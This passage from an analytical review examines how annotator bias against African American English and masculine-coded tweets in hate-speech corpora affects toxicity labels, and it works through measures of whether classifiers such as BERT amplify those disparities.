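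The most natural reading of the 77% is that e^b₃, the factor by which the interaction multiplies the odds, is about 1.77. The odds of a hateful label for Black men's tweets would then be 77% higher than the separate effects of race and gender predict. The figure comes from the regression, and Kim and colleagues' chart of it shows one estimate for each predictor, with the interaction term as the predictor for Black men. This reading is uncertain because the paper prints no table of coefficients. Kim and colleagues also write in the abstract that Black men's tweets were more likely to be labelled hateful "compared to the others", which suggests a comparison with everyone else.

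The same interaction factor can produce quite different gaps, depending on the rates for the other three groups. If annotators label 3% of white men's and white women's tweets hateful and 4% of Black women's, a factor of 1.77 gives a rate of 6.9% for Black men, which is 72% above the rate for Black women and 129% above the rate for white authors.

"Up to" is also unclear, since it could refer to the larger of the two models' estimates or to the upper end of an error bar. If the 3.7 is an odds ratio, it overstates the ratio of probabilities, because "abusive" is a common label. For example, multiplying the odds by 3.7 would raise a rate of 25% to 55%, which is 2.2 times as high.

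Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence is correlational and that their regressions leave out variables that probably matter, such as which slurs or swear words a tweet contains. The inferred race and gender labels also contain errors. Kim and colleagues think an effect as large as the racial one would remain despite these errors, but that the 77% effect might not. They write that the findings "should not be taken at their face value".

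Errors in the gender classifier alone could easily produce the 77%. Suppose annotators treat Black men and Black women identically, but the classifier associates hostility with men and so labels 50% of the ordinary AAE tweets male and 64% of the hateful ones. The odds of "hateful" would then appear 1.78 times as high for Black men as for Black women. If the classifier made no such mistake on white authors' tweets, the regression would attribute this entire difference to the interaction of race and gender.

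Kim and colleagues controlled for party in case the annotators were politically biased, which they thought likely if the annotators were American. Only about one in ten annotators was American, so the control is less reassuring than it looks.

*Intersectional Identities and Machine Learning* (Fitzsimons, 2022) also found that annotators gave the labels "abusive", "hateful" and "spam" more often to tweets whose language suggested certain racial and intersectional groups. The Founta corpus uses these same labels, so the study may have reanalyzed the same tweets rather than independently confirmed the finding.

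### Three corpora and one large interaction

Maronikolakis and colleagues counted labels in three corpora, so readers can check whether the pattern is general. The table gives the percentage of each group's posts that annotators labelled hateful. The last column is the additive interaction of dialect and gender.

| Corpus | AAE masculine | AAE feminine | SAE masculine | SAE feminine | Additive interaction |
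|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Founta | 27.9 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 2.4 | +16.0 points |
| Davidson | 6.8 | 5.2 | 3.6 | 2.3 | +0.3 points |
| HateXplain | 19.4 | 5.6 | 34.4 | 16.0 | −4.6 points |

Only the Founta corpus shows a large interaction, and the effect is too large to be explained by sampling error. The corpus has 971 masculine AAE tweets and 787 feminine ones, and even if the two SAE groups had only 1,000 tweets each, the margin of error would be about 4 points.

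In HateXplain, the racial gap is reversed and annotators labelled a larger share of SAE posts hateful, probably because many of the posts come from Gab, a network popular with the American far right. Maronikolakis and colleagues summarise their findings as strong bias against AAE, masculine and masculine AAE tweets, but for the label "hateful", only the bias against masculine posts holds in all three corpora.

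The Davidson figures are doubtful for another reason. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found a very slight negative correlation (−0.06) between the "hate speech" label in that corpus and a tweet's AAE score, so annotators gave AAE tweets that label no more often than other tweets, and perhaps less. In the table, AAE tweets receive it almost twice as often. The two studies may have kept different tweets, since Maronikolakis and colleagues needed a gender for each one, but the conflict is a reason not to rely on this row.

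A broader label makes the gender difference in the Founta corpus almost disappear:

| Founta corpus, % of tweets | AAE masculine | AAE feminine | SAE masculine | SAE feminine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any toxic label (abusive or hateful) | 81.7 | 78.2 | 13.1 | 13.8 |
| Hateful | 27.9 | 8.8 | 5.5 | 2.4 |
| Hateful, as a share of those with a toxic label | 34 | 11 | 42 | 17 |

Many developers merge "abusive" and "hateful" into one toxic category. With the labels merged, the gap between dialects is 64 to 69 points, the gap between genders is at most 3.5, and the interaction between dialect and gender is about 4. A classifier trained on these labels therefore learns from data with a very large racial disparity but little intersectional disparity.

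The bottom row suggests that two effects contribute to the 16 points. Dialect seems to determine whether annotators call a tweet toxic at all. Gender seems to determine which toxic label they choose, since they prefer "hateful" to "abusive" much more often for masculine tweets in both dialects. Two such effects multiply. If they multiplied exactly, the rate for masculine AAE tweets would be 8.8 × 5.5 / 2.4 = 20.2%, but the actual rate is 27.9%. Separate multiplicative effects would therefore account for about half of the additive interaction, leaving just under 8 points.

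On the logistic scale, the interaction factor in the Founta corpus is 1.69, close to Kim and colleagues' 1.77. This somewhat supports reading their figure as an interaction, although the two studies assigned identities differently and the match could be a coincidence. The factor is 0.84 in the Davidson corpus. In HateXplain it is 1.47, so the interaction there is positive in odds, although it is negative in percentage points.

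Errors in guessing gender could also explain part of the Founta result. The gender classifier labelled 80% of the roughly 340 hateful AAE tweets as masculine, compared with 49% of the other AAE tweets. Either men wrote most of the tweets that annotators labelled hateful, or the classifier was more likely to label hateful language as masculine.

### Annotation error or real difference

A label disparity doesn't by itself show that annotators were wrong, because the tweets in one group might be more toxic. Even a perfect annotator would then label that group's tweets toxic more often.

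Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is not inherently more toxic in one dialect than another, and add that checking this would require a deep understanding of the social norms around profanity. The assumption seems reasonable for speech in general, but much less so for these corpora, which are not samples of average tweets. Every tweet in the Davidson corpus contains a Hatebase term, and the Founta corpus includes tweets added deliberately because they were likely to be abusive. If tweets were selected for profanity, and AAE speakers use some of those words among friends, then the selected AAE tweets are unrepresentative of what AAE speakers write.

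Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on the Founta corpus and ran it on a much larger collection of tweets that had not been selected for toxicity. On average, it gave tweets in African American English (AAE) a 25% chance of being abusive and white-aligned tweets 11%. Both figures include whatever bias the classifier learned, but they are far below the roughly 80% of AAE tweets that annotators labelled toxic in the corpus.

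They also ran their classifiers on tweets by survey participants who had stated their race. The classifier trained on the Davidson corpus called 20.0% of Black participants' tweets offensive and 13.5% of white participants' tweets, about 1.5 times as many. When they compared AAE with white-aligned tweets instead, the ratio was 2.1. A dialect-based comparison therefore exaggerates the gap between Black and white authors, though the gap between authors is real. (Sap and colleagues did not split it by gender.)

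The definitions given to annotators can make it hard to tell whether a label is wrong. The Founta corpus defines abusive language as "any strongly impolite, rude, or hurtful language using profanity". An annotator may find a friendly greeting containing a reclaimed slur rude, even though the people in the conversation don't. Calling the label "abusive" a mistake assumes that the people in the conversation are the right judges. This assumption is sensible because the classifier is meant to protect conversations, but it is not part of the definition.

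The label "hateful", defined as expressing hatred towards an individual or group, leaves less room for that kind of disagreement, because a friendly greeting expresses no hatred. A high rate of "hateful" labels on harmless tweets is therefore more likely to be error. The most direct test would be a careful rereading of the roughly 271 masculine AAE tweets labelled hateful, but nobody has published one.

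### Telling annotators about the dialect

Sap and colleagues tested part of the question with an experiment. They chose 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta corpora, balanced by dialect and label, and paid crowdworkers to judge them. Five workers judged each tweet in each of three conditions, and no worker took part in more than one:

- In the control condition, workers saw only the tweet.
- In the dialect condition, they also saw which dialect the software had assigned to the tweet, with instructions to treat dialect as a proxy for the author's race.
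- In the race condition, the instructions asked them to consider the author's likely race, so that an AAE tweet probably had a Black author.

Workers said whether the tweet was offensive to them and whether it could be offensive to anyone. For AAE tweets, they answered as follows:

| Question | Condition | No | Maybe | Yes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive to anyone? | Control | 32.3% | 25.1% | 42.5% |
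| | Dialect | 44.1% | 22.7% | 33.1% |
| | Race | 41.4% | 28.4% | 30.1% |
| Offensive to you? | Control | 60.6% | 12.5% | 26.9% |
| | Dialect | 64.0% | 12.8% | 23.2% |
| | Race | 67.0% | 15.0% | 18.0% |

All the changes from the control condition were statistically significant, except that the dialect condition did not significantly change what offended the workers themselves. Since the tweets were the same throughout, the differences can't come from their content. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026), an overview of bias in moderation, concludes that part of the problem comes from annotation rather than the text, which seems right.

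It is harder to say how large a part. Information about the author removed between a fifth and a third of the "yes" answers, so most remained. Sap and colleagues also point out that people who don't want to seem prejudiced may soften their answers once someone mentions race, in which case the control answers would be more honest. These figures also cover only AAE tweets, so if the instructions made workers more lenient towards every tweet, the gap between dialects would shrink by less than the table suggests.

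Majority voting can magnify a change of this size, removing a larger share of the final offensive labels than of the individual offensive votes. If each of five workers independently has a 42.5% chance of calling a tweet offensive, a majority will do so 36% of the time, but only 21% of the time if each worker's chance is 33.1%. This is an extreme case because real tweets are not all equally ambiguous.

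Because the experiment concerns offensiveness and race, it helps explain the large racial gap in toxic labels but not the 16-point interaction for "hateful". To explain that interaction, researchers would need to show annotators the same tweets with the author described as a Black man, a Black woman, a white man or a white woman. Kim and colleagues called for an experiment of this kind. It would not be very expensive, since detecting an interaction of 7 points at "yes" rates of around 35% would take roughly 1,500 independent judgments under each description.

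The study's control workers, a new group, gave answers that correlated fairly well with the original labels in the Davidson corpus (0.59) but only weakly in the Founta corpus (0.33). The Founta corpus is also the only one with a large interaction.

### Who does the rating

Three-quarters of the workers in that experiment described themselves as white. If the disparity comes from outsiders misreading Black authors, Black annotators should produce different labels.

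*Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), a later study led by Sap, found that women rated anti-Black posts as more offensive than men did, and Black annotators rated them as more offensive than white annotators did, by about 0.3 standard deviations in each case. For AAE posts, neither the annotators' race nor their gender made a significant difference. Their beliefs mattered more. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate AAE as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. White annotators also rated AAE tweets as more racist than vulgar tweets, but Black annotators did not.

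In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022) set up separate pools of African American raters, LGBTQ raters and control raters who were neither, all of them American. Five raters from each pool judged each of 25,500 Civil Comments posts, two-thirds of which were chosen because they mentioned African Americans or LGBTQ people. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 0.986 times the African American pool's (interval 0.968 to 1.004), which was not a significant difference.

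On the narrower labels, African American raters were slightly more likely than the control pool to mark a comment as an identity attack or as profane, and slightly less likely to mark it as an insult. The clearest difference was for threats, where their odds of applying the label were 1.4 times those of the control pool.

Two groups of raters can give similar ratings on average and still disagree about individual comments. On 12.4% of the comments, the average ratings of the African American and control pools were at least one point apart on a four-point scale. Of these comments, 71% mentioned an identity, compared with 49.5% of the comments on which the pools agreed exactly. Some of these disagreements must be due to chance, since any two sets of five people will sometimes differ by that much.

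The design probably reduced the differences. To take part, raters had to answer at least 75% of a set of screening questions correctly, which favours people who already share Jigsaw's idea of toxicity. They also judged comments on news sites, chosen for the groups they mentioned rather than for their authors' dialect. A null result there is weak evidence of how Black annotators would label AAE tweets.

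Goyal and colleagues did not compare raters by gender, so the study can't show whether Black men and Black women rate differently. They assigned each rater with more than one of the studied identities to only one pool and limited the share of such raters, so that at most 6.75% of the African American pool would also be LGBTQ. This kept the pools separate but left too few people with both identities to draw conclusions about them.

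Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023), in *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, did look for interactions among raters. They studied 252 people in the United States and India who judged whether a chatbot's replies were safe, in 1,340 conversations designed to provoke bad ones. With 60 to 104 raters per conversation, they could separate the effect of a rater's group from individual strictness and from the conversation itself. Their main model has the form

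rating ~ race × (gender + age + education + phase) + rater + conversation

The multiplication sign means the model includes interactions with race. "Phase" is the round of data collection. The last two terms give every rater and every conversation its own baseline, so that hundreds of ratings from one very strict rater don't count as independent evidence about a group.

Raters' race alone made no clear difference to whether they called a reply unsafe, and their gender alone probably made a small one. Race and gender together mattered more, in ways that averaging over gender would have hidden. South Asian women were more likely than white raters to call a reply unsafe, and East Asian women were about half as likely as white men to do so.

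The findings are tentative. The East Asian group had only 24 raters, so the second result is based on perhaps a dozen women. Models with and without interactions predicted ratings about equally well. The paper is also inconsistent about age, reporting in one place that older raters gave fewer "safe" ratings and in another that younger raters were more likely to answer "unsafe". The race and gender interactions that Homan and colleagues emphasise don't involve Black raters, of whom there were 30. Still, the study makes it plausible that a label disparity for Black men depends on the combined identities of the annotators as well as those of the people who wrote the texts, and no audit of the three corpora has been able to check this.

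In *ModelCitizens*, Suvarna, Chance and colleagues (2025) compared toxicity ratings from members and non-members of eight groups, including Black people, women and Asians. The 6,822 items are machine-generated statements about these groups, many set in an invented conversation. Three members of the relevant group and three non-members rated each item from 1 to 5, and an average above 3 counted as toxic.

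Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of the items. Outsiders more often saw toxicity, particularly in statements about Black people, LGBTQ people and women. But for statements about Asians, outsiders tended to miss harm that Asian raters saw. If developers train a classifier mainly on outsiders' labels, its errors should tend to be false positives for some groups and false negatives for others.

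Suvarna and colleagues recommend treating insiders' labels as the standard. A model they trained on insiders' labels classified 75.2% of the 669 test items correctly, compared with 72.3% for one trained on outsiders' labels, a difference of about 19 items. But the test counted insiders' labels as correct, which favors the first model by construction. Training on everyone's labels together gave 74.9%, only two items fewer than training on insiders' labels.

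These results concern the identity a statement mentions, so they don't show how insiders would label posts by Black men. They also don't cover combined identities, which Suvarna and colleagues leave to future work. The insiders for a statement about Black women could be defined as Black women, all Black people or all women.

Members of the same group also disagree with each other. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked members of the Black, LGBTQ and women's communities to judge 100 posts for each of three slurs that some members have reclaimed. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.06 among Black annotators judging posts with the n-word, and 0.15 and 0.21 for the other two slurs. Telling annotators to assume that a post's author belonged to the group barely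 raised agreement.

The study had only 21 participants, six of whom labeled posts containing the n-word, and recruitment was mostly through professional networks in AI. Short posts without context are also hard for anyone to judge. Still, the finding casts doubt on the idea that hiring Black annotators would settle which AAE tweets are harmless. Agreement was low for the vocabulary behind many of the false positives on AAE, so a panel's majority label on such posts may depend heavily on which insiders were on it.

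### How biased labels hide a biased model

Suppose a group writes 1,000 posts, of which 100 are toxic. Annotators label all 100 as toxic, but also mislabel 200 harmless posts as toxic. A classifier that reproduces their labels perfectly flags 300 posts. An auditor who trusts the labels finds no false positives among the 700 posts labeled harmless, so the measured FPR is 0. But 900 posts are actually harmless and the classifier flags 200 of them, so the true FPR is 22%.

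Better classifiers look worse on this test:

| Classifier | Posts flagged | Measured FPR | Measured FNR | True FPR | True FNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copies the labels | 300 | 0% | 0% | 22% | 0% |
| Avoids half of the annotators' mistakes | 200 | 0% | 33% | 11% | 0% |
| Makes no mistakes | 100 | 0% | 67% | 0% | 0% |

A developer who chose between these three classifiers by their measured error rates would pick the worst one. The perfect classifier seems to miss two-thirds of the group's toxic posts because 200 of the 300 posts that annotators marked toxic are harmless.

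Biased labels can also hide an interaction. Suppose annotators wrongly mark as toxic 22% of harmless posts by Black men and 5% of those by Black women, white men and white women. A classifier that reproduces their labels has a true additive interaction of 17 points, but the interaction measured against their labels is zero. No fairness measure based on error rates against these labels would detect it, however finely the auditor divides the groups.

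When annotators mark harmless posts as toxic but don't miss toxic ones, the true rate is

true FPR = e × c + (1 − e) × m

Here e is the share of harmless posts that annotators wrongly marked as toxic, c is the share of those mislabeled posts that the classifier flags, and m is the measured FPR. A classifier trained on the labels usually flags a larger share of the posts that annotators marked as toxic than of the posts they didn't, so c is larger than m and the measured FPR is too low.

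Among tweets that annotators had not labelled offensive, the classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the Davidson corpus flagged 46% of those in AAE as offensive, compared with 9% of the white-aligned ones. The figures for the label "abusive" were 26% and 4.5% with their Founta classifier. If annotators also over-labelled AAE tweets, as the priming experiment suggests, the true FPRs for AAE are even higher.

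Labels can hide a large gap between groups even when they are equally reliable for each. Annotators labeled 81.7% of masculine AAE tweets in the Founta corpus toxic. If a quarter of each group's toxic labels were wrong, about the proportion of "yes" answers that priming removed for AAE tweets, 20.4% of masculine AAE tweets would be harmless but labeled toxic, in addition to the 18.3% labeled harmless. A classifier that copied the labels would have an FPR of 0% for every group when audited against them, but its true FPR for masculine AAE tweets would be 20.4 / 38.7, or 53%. The same calculation gives 3.6% for masculine SAE tweets, only 13.1% of which were labeled toxic.

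Auditors can estimate the true FPR by having people reread a random sample of the posts, including those on which the classifier and the original label agree. If an auditor rechecked 200 masculine AAE tweets labeled toxic and found a quarter of them harmless, the margin of error would be plus or minus 6 percentage points, and the true FPR of the copying classifier would lie between about 46% and 58%. That range accounts only for sampling error. A different panel might judge a different share of the same 200 tweets harmless, so the auditor should calculate the FPR separately for each panel and tell the panels the authors' dialect and any known context.

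## Whether classifiers amplify the disparities in their labels

A classifier trained on labels that differ between groups can reproduce the gap, amplify it or shrink it. Suppose annotators marked 40% of Black men's posts and 15% of white men's posts as toxic, a gap of 25 points. A classifier that flags 40% and 15% reproduces the gap. One that flags 50% and 12% amplifies it to 38 points, and one that flags 31% and 15% shrinks it to 16. Better labels would remove a reproduced gap, but an amplified one also calls for a change to the model or its threshold.

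### How flag rates depend on error rates

Let p be the share of a group's posts that annotators labelled toxic. The classifier flags some of those posts correctly and some of the others wrongly, so

flag rate = TPR × p + FPR × (1 − p)

With a TPR of 70% and an FPR of 5% for everyone, the classifier flags 31% of Black men's posts and just under 15% of white men's. That is the shrinking classifier above. Subtracting one group's flag rate from the other's gives the general rule for equal error rates:

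gap in flag rates = (TPR − FPR) × gap in label rates

The difference between TPR and FPR can't exceed 1, so a classifier with the same error rates for both groups can't widen the gap between them. It can't increase the ratio either, which in the example falls from 2.7 in the labels to 2.1 in the flags. If a classifier does amplify a disparity, its TPR or FPR, measured against the labels, must differ between the groups.

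The rule also applies to interactions. If all four combinations of race and gender have the same TPR and FPR, the additive interaction in the flags equals the interaction in the labels multiplied by (TPR − FPR). A classifier with a TPR of 50% and an FPR of 3% would reduce the 16-point interaction in the Founta corpus's "hateful" labels to 7.5 points.

Unequal errors don't always amplify the disparity in the labels. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) show why in *BRIDGE the Gap*, a study of automated scoring of science tests. The share of a group's posts that the classifier flags, minus the share that annotators labeled toxic, equals the group's false positives minus its false negatives, when both are shares of all the group's posts. Suppose annotators label 40% of Black men's posts and 15% of white men's posts toxic. The classifier wrongly flags 10% of all Black men's posts and misses another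 10%, while the two figures for white men are 1% and 1%. It therefore also flags 40% and 15%, so the disparity doesn't grow. But the false positive rate, which is the share of non-toxic posts that are flagged, is 16.7% for Black men and 1.2% for white men.

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found that COMPAS, the pre-trial risk tool, showed almost no bias amplification between two racial groups at nearly every threshold, but a large gap in false positive rates at every realistic threshold.

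### Where amplification comes from

One cause of amplification is the threshold for flagging a tweet. Suppose a model can't tell apart the tweets in a set of AAE tweets, 70% of which annotators labelled offensive. Its best estimate for each is a probability of 0.7, so at a threshold of 0.5 it flags them all. If annotators labelled 30% of a similar set of SAE tweets offensive, the model scores each at 0.3 and flags none. The flagging rates then differ by 100 percentage points, while the labels and average scores differ by only 40.

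The same classifier can amplify a disparity in a common label and erase one in a rare label. If annotators called 7% of the AAE tweets and 4% of the SAE tweets hateful, the model's scores never reach 0.5, so it flags nothing. This removes the disparity, but the model also misses every tweet that annotators called hateful. Real tweets do differ from one another, and the better a model separates the tweets that annotators marked from those they didn't, the smaller either effect can be.

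Scarcity is another cause. Training usually minimises the average error over all examples, so each group counts in proportion to its size. *When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) shows mathematically that standard training can produce stereotyped predictors that neglect features specific to a minority. In the test data that Wang, Wu and colleagues studied, high-scoring answers by English learners made up less than 1% of all answers, and they argue that models therefore underrate such students. Harmless AAE tweets are about as rare in the Davidson corpus, where Maronikolakis and colleagues count roughly 230 among almost 25,000 tweets. A model that misclassified all of them would lose less than one percentage point of accuracy.

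How much of a label disparity reaches the model also depends on what the text reveals about its author. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026), which deals with judging applicants, derives a formula for a model's average prediction before any threshold is applied. In it, the bias passed on from the labels equals the difference in label bias between men and women, multiplied by a factor that grows as the inputs reveal gender more clearly. Suppose annotators over-label Black men's posts by 10 points more than Black women's. If the model can estimate from the text an average 65% chance of a male author for the men's posts and 35% for the women's, the factor is 0.3, and 3 of the 10 points carry over to the model's average prediction.

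Because tweets show the writer's dialect but mostly not their gender, a classifier is likely to inherit most of a disparity between dialects from its labels, but only part of an extra disparity for Black men. Audits that infer gender from the text may not detect this reduction in the extra disparity, because the classifier can pick up the same signals of gender.

An early experiment suggests that classifiers can pick up little of the disparity in their labels. In *Like trainer, like bot?*, Binns, Veale and colleagues (2017) trained separate classifiers on men's and women's toxicity ratings of Wikipedia comments. Women had rated the comments slightly less toxic on average. When tested against women's ratings, the classifiers trained on men's ratings had a true positive rate (TPR) of 42%, and those trained on women's had 43%. Against men's ratings, the rates were 46% and 47%. The TPR thus differed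 by one point depending on whose ratings were used for training, and by four depending on whose were used for testing. Women agreed with each other less than men did, which may have made their ratings harder to predict. Binns and colleagues describe the result as more false positives by women's standards, but the lower TPR they report means that the classifiers missed more of the comments women considered toxic.

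### Four measures of amplification

The measures below all compare predictions with labels, and they can disagree. Take four equally large groups:

| Authors | Labelled toxic | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Black men | 40% | 50% |
| Black women | 30% | 30% |
| White men | 15% | 12% |
| White women | 15% | 12% |

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, introduced the first measure for image recognition. They asked what share of the people shown doing an activity were women. In their training pictures of cooking the figure was 66%, and in the model's output it was 84%. Their measure takes every group whose share of an activity exceeds an equal split, adds up the changes in those shares, and averages over activities:

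Mean amplification = (1/number of activities) × Σ (share in predictions − share in labels)

The average was 5 points across 212 activities. In the table, Black men account for 40% of the toxic labels and 48.1% of the flags, while Black women account for 30% of the labels and 28.8% of the flags. The measure is therefore 6.9 points.

This measure is misleading when groups differ in size. In Wang and Russakovsky's example, men appeared in 56% of the pictures with ovens, so the measure associated ovens with men. But the dataset had about 2.5 times as many men as women, so men were under-represented in those pictures. The measure would make the opposite mistake on the Founta corpus. Annotators labelled 27.9% of masculine AAE tweets hateful, a far higher share than in any other group, but the group is so small that it supplies only about 19% of the hateful tweets with a known dialect and gender.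 That is below an equal split of 25%, so the measure would leave the group out.

Wang and Russakovsky also found that the original measure mixes up two errors, predicting the activity from the person's gender and predicting the gender from the activity. The model of Zhao and colleagues linked keyboards with men too strongly, but it actually found too few keyboards in pictures of men. The fault lay in its guesses about gender. A toxicity classifier doesn't predict who wrote a post, so only the first direction applies:

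Directional amplification = (1/number of groups) × Σ ±[flag rate(g) − label rate(g)]

The sign is plus for groups whose label rate is above the overall rate and minus for the others. In the table this gives (10 + 0 + 3 + 3)/4, or 4 points. (With several labels, the measure averages over those too.)

The directional measure can also mislead when the classifier flags more posts than the annotators did. Suppose one group has a label rate of 40% and three have 15%, and the classifier flags 5 points more of every group's posts. The gaps between groups haven't changed, but the measure is −2.5 points, as if they had shrunk. Wang and Russakovsky avoid most of this problem by choosing a threshold at which the model predicts as many positives as the labels contain. When they recalibrated the gender predictions in one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments this way, the original measure fell from 0.040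 to 0.001, whereas Zhao and colleagues' own correction had only reduced it to 0.021.

Foulds and colleagues adapt differential fairness to measure amplification by subtracting the ε of the labels from the ε of the predictions. In the table, ε is ln(40/15) = 0.98 for the labels and ln(50/12) = 1.43 for the flags. The amplification is 0.45, so the most extreme ratio between groups has grown by a factor of 1.56. On COMPAS data with several protected attributes, the largest ratio between groups was about 1.7 in the labels. It was 2.2 when Foulds and colleagues summed an ordinary classifier's probabilities and 2.5 when they counted its decisions, so the threshold contributed part of the increase. On Census data, the decisions amplified slightly less than the probabilities. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) also reports amplification on COMPAS data, using a simple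 logistic regression. The ratio between racial groups moved further from equality, from 0.48 in the data to 0.3755 in the predictions.

The last measure, adjusted disparate impact, comes from Lalor, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Benchmarking Intersectional Biases in NLP*. It divides the ratio of flag rates by the ratio of label rates:

Adjusted disparate impact = [flag rate(a) / flag rate(b)] ÷ [label rate(a) / label rate(b)]

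For Black men against white women, the classifier's ratio divided by the label ratio is 4.17/2.67, or 1.56. A value of 1 means that the classifier inherits the label ratio unchanged. Any other value is ambiguous without the label ratio. A value of 0.8 could mean that the classifier shrank a disparity by moving the ratio from 1.5 to 1.2, or that it widened one by moving the ratio from 0.8 to 0.64.

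None of these measures isolates the combination of race and gender. In the table, the additive interaction rises from 10 points in the labels to 20 in the flags. An auditor who wants to know whether a classifier amplifies a disparity specific to Black men has to calculate the change in this interaction separately.

All four also treat the labels as the standard, so a perfectly accurate model has zero amplification by definition. Wang and Russakovsky warn against using such measures when the labels reflect past bias, as toxicity labels can.

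### BERT on the Davidson corpus

Of the researchers discussed here, only Maronikolakis and colleagues published figures that allow a comparison of labels and predictions for masculine AAE tweets. They trained BERT on a random sample of the Davidson corpus and again on a balanced sample of the same size, which had 3,000 tweets for each dialect, 1,750 for each gender, and 8,000 with no dialect or gender label. The paper calls these 8,000 "neutral", which presumably refers to the missing identities, since annotators labelled fewer than 5,000 tweets in the corpus neutral. The table gives the percentage of tweets in each category.

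| | Offensive: labels | Random sample | Balanced sample | Hateful: labels | Random sample | Balanced sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAE masculine | 88.5 | 91.2 | 92.1 | 6.8 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| AAE feminine | 88.0 | 94.3 | 93.1 | 5.2 | 2.7 | 0.7 |
| SAE masculine | 19.4 | 19.3 | 22.8 | 3.6 | 3.4 | 6.2 |
| SAE feminine | 47.8 | 53.2 | 46.4 | 2.3 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| Ratio, AAE to SAE masculine | 4.56 | 4.73 | 4.04 | 1.89 | 0.71 | 0.34 |

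With the random sample, the model slightly amplified the disparity in "offensive" and reversed the one in "hateful". Annotators called masculine AAE tweets hateful almost twice as often as masculine SAE tweets, but the model called them hateful less often than masculine SAE tweets. One would expect this pattern because "offensive" is a common label and "hateful" is a rare one.

The two changes are probably connected. Annotators marked 95.3% of masculine AAE tweets and 23.0% of masculine SAE tweets as either hateful or offensive, and the model flagged 93.6% and 22.7%. The ratio between the two groups is 4.1 in both cases. The model seems to have labeled many of the hateful AAE tweets as offensive, which raised the offensive ratio without increasing the total number of tweets flagged. If a site hides both kinds of post, the classifier reproduces the disparity in the labels without increasing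 it.

Even that conclusion is tentative, because the label percentages describe the full corpus and the predictions describe a sample from it. The sampling preserved the overall mix of labels, but not necessarily the mix within each combined group. The counts may also be small. If the predictions cover a tenth of the corpus, the hateful ratio of 0.71 is based on about eight masculine AAE tweets and four masculine SAE tweets. The predictions also come from a single training run. Wang and Russakovsky retrained image models with different random seeds and found that amplification varied a good deal while accuracy barely changed, so a change from 4.56 to 4.73 could easily be noise.

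The interaction also changed little from the labels to the predictions. For "offensive", it rose from 28.9 points to 30.8. It was large mainly because both the annotators and the model marked SAE women's tweets offensive far more often than SAE men's, but marked almost all AAE tweets offensive, which left little room for a gender gap.

These percentages don't reveal the error rates. Annotators labelled 95.3% of masculine AAE tweets toxic, and the model flagged 93.6%. Its FPR could be anywhere from zero, if it flagged no neutral tweets and missed 1.8% of the toxic ones, to 100%, if it flagged every neutral tweet and missed 6.7% of the toxic ones. Sap and colleagues' FPR of 46% for AAE tweets in the same corpus suggests that the model's FPR is well above zero.

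Balancing the training data narrowed the gender gap but slightly widened the racial gap. The model trained on the random sample left 33.8% of masculine tweets and 27.7% of feminine tweets unflagged. After balancing, both figures were about 25%, because the model flagged more tweets from both groups, especially masculine tweets. The share left unflagged fell from 4.9% to 4.3% for AAE and rose from 53.1% to 54.3% for SAE.

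Maronikolakis and colleagues suggest that annotation bias explains the failure. This is plausible because balancing changed how many AAE tweets the model saw but not their labels, and annotators had marked 97% of AAE tweets offensive or hateful. Adding more tweets with such labels would reinforce the association between AAE and offensiveness. The words that most influenced the model in AAE tweets also included a reclaimed slur, which is consistent with this explanation. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found something similar in simulations on other datasets. Even when label bias against a disadvantaged group was fairly weak, adding more of its members to the training data could make matters worse, and leaving the group out altogether was sometimes preferable.

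### Ten tasks, one of them hate speech

Lalor and colleagues ran a much larger comparison and reached a seemingly gloomier conclusion, that bias is "often amplified across demographic dimensions". Here "amplified" means that disparities grow as one combines more attributes, and most of that growth is in tasks unrelated to toxicity.

The study covers five datasets and ten tasks. Four tasks estimate people's anxiety, health literacy, numeracy and trust in doctors from written answers. Four more predict personality traits, and one classifies the sentiment of drug reviews. The last is hate speech detection on the English part of Huang and colleagues' corpus. For each task, the researchers trained BERT, the related model RoBERTa, and an older type of neural network, each with and without a treatment to remove gender bias. They ran every post through a model that hadn't been trained on it.

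The table gives the adjusted disparate impact for untreated BERT. The number of attributes combined is in brackets, and figures for combinations are averages.

| Task | Gender only | Combined | More combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.99 | 0.98 (2) | 0.97 (3) |
| Sentiment | 0.95 | 0.97 (2) | – |
| Trust in doctors | 1.03 | 1.09 (3) | 1.09 (5) |
| Anxiety | 1.04 | 0.89 (3) | 1.04 (5) |
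| Health literacy | 1.01 | 0.80 (3) | 0.61 (5) |
| Numeracy | 1.21 | 2.46 (3) | 3.23 (5) |
| Extraversion | 0.93 | 1.46 (3) | 1.58 (5) |
| Emotional stability | 1.11 | 1.24 (3) | 1.31 (5) |
| Perceiving | 1.01 | 1.38 (2) | – |
| Thinking | 0.86 | 1.12 (2) | – |

For hate speech, the predictions reproduce the ratios in the labels almost exactly, even with three attributes. RoBERTa's figures are nearly the same (1.00, 0.98 and 0.96). The older network departs further from the labels (0.97, 0.80 and 0.82).

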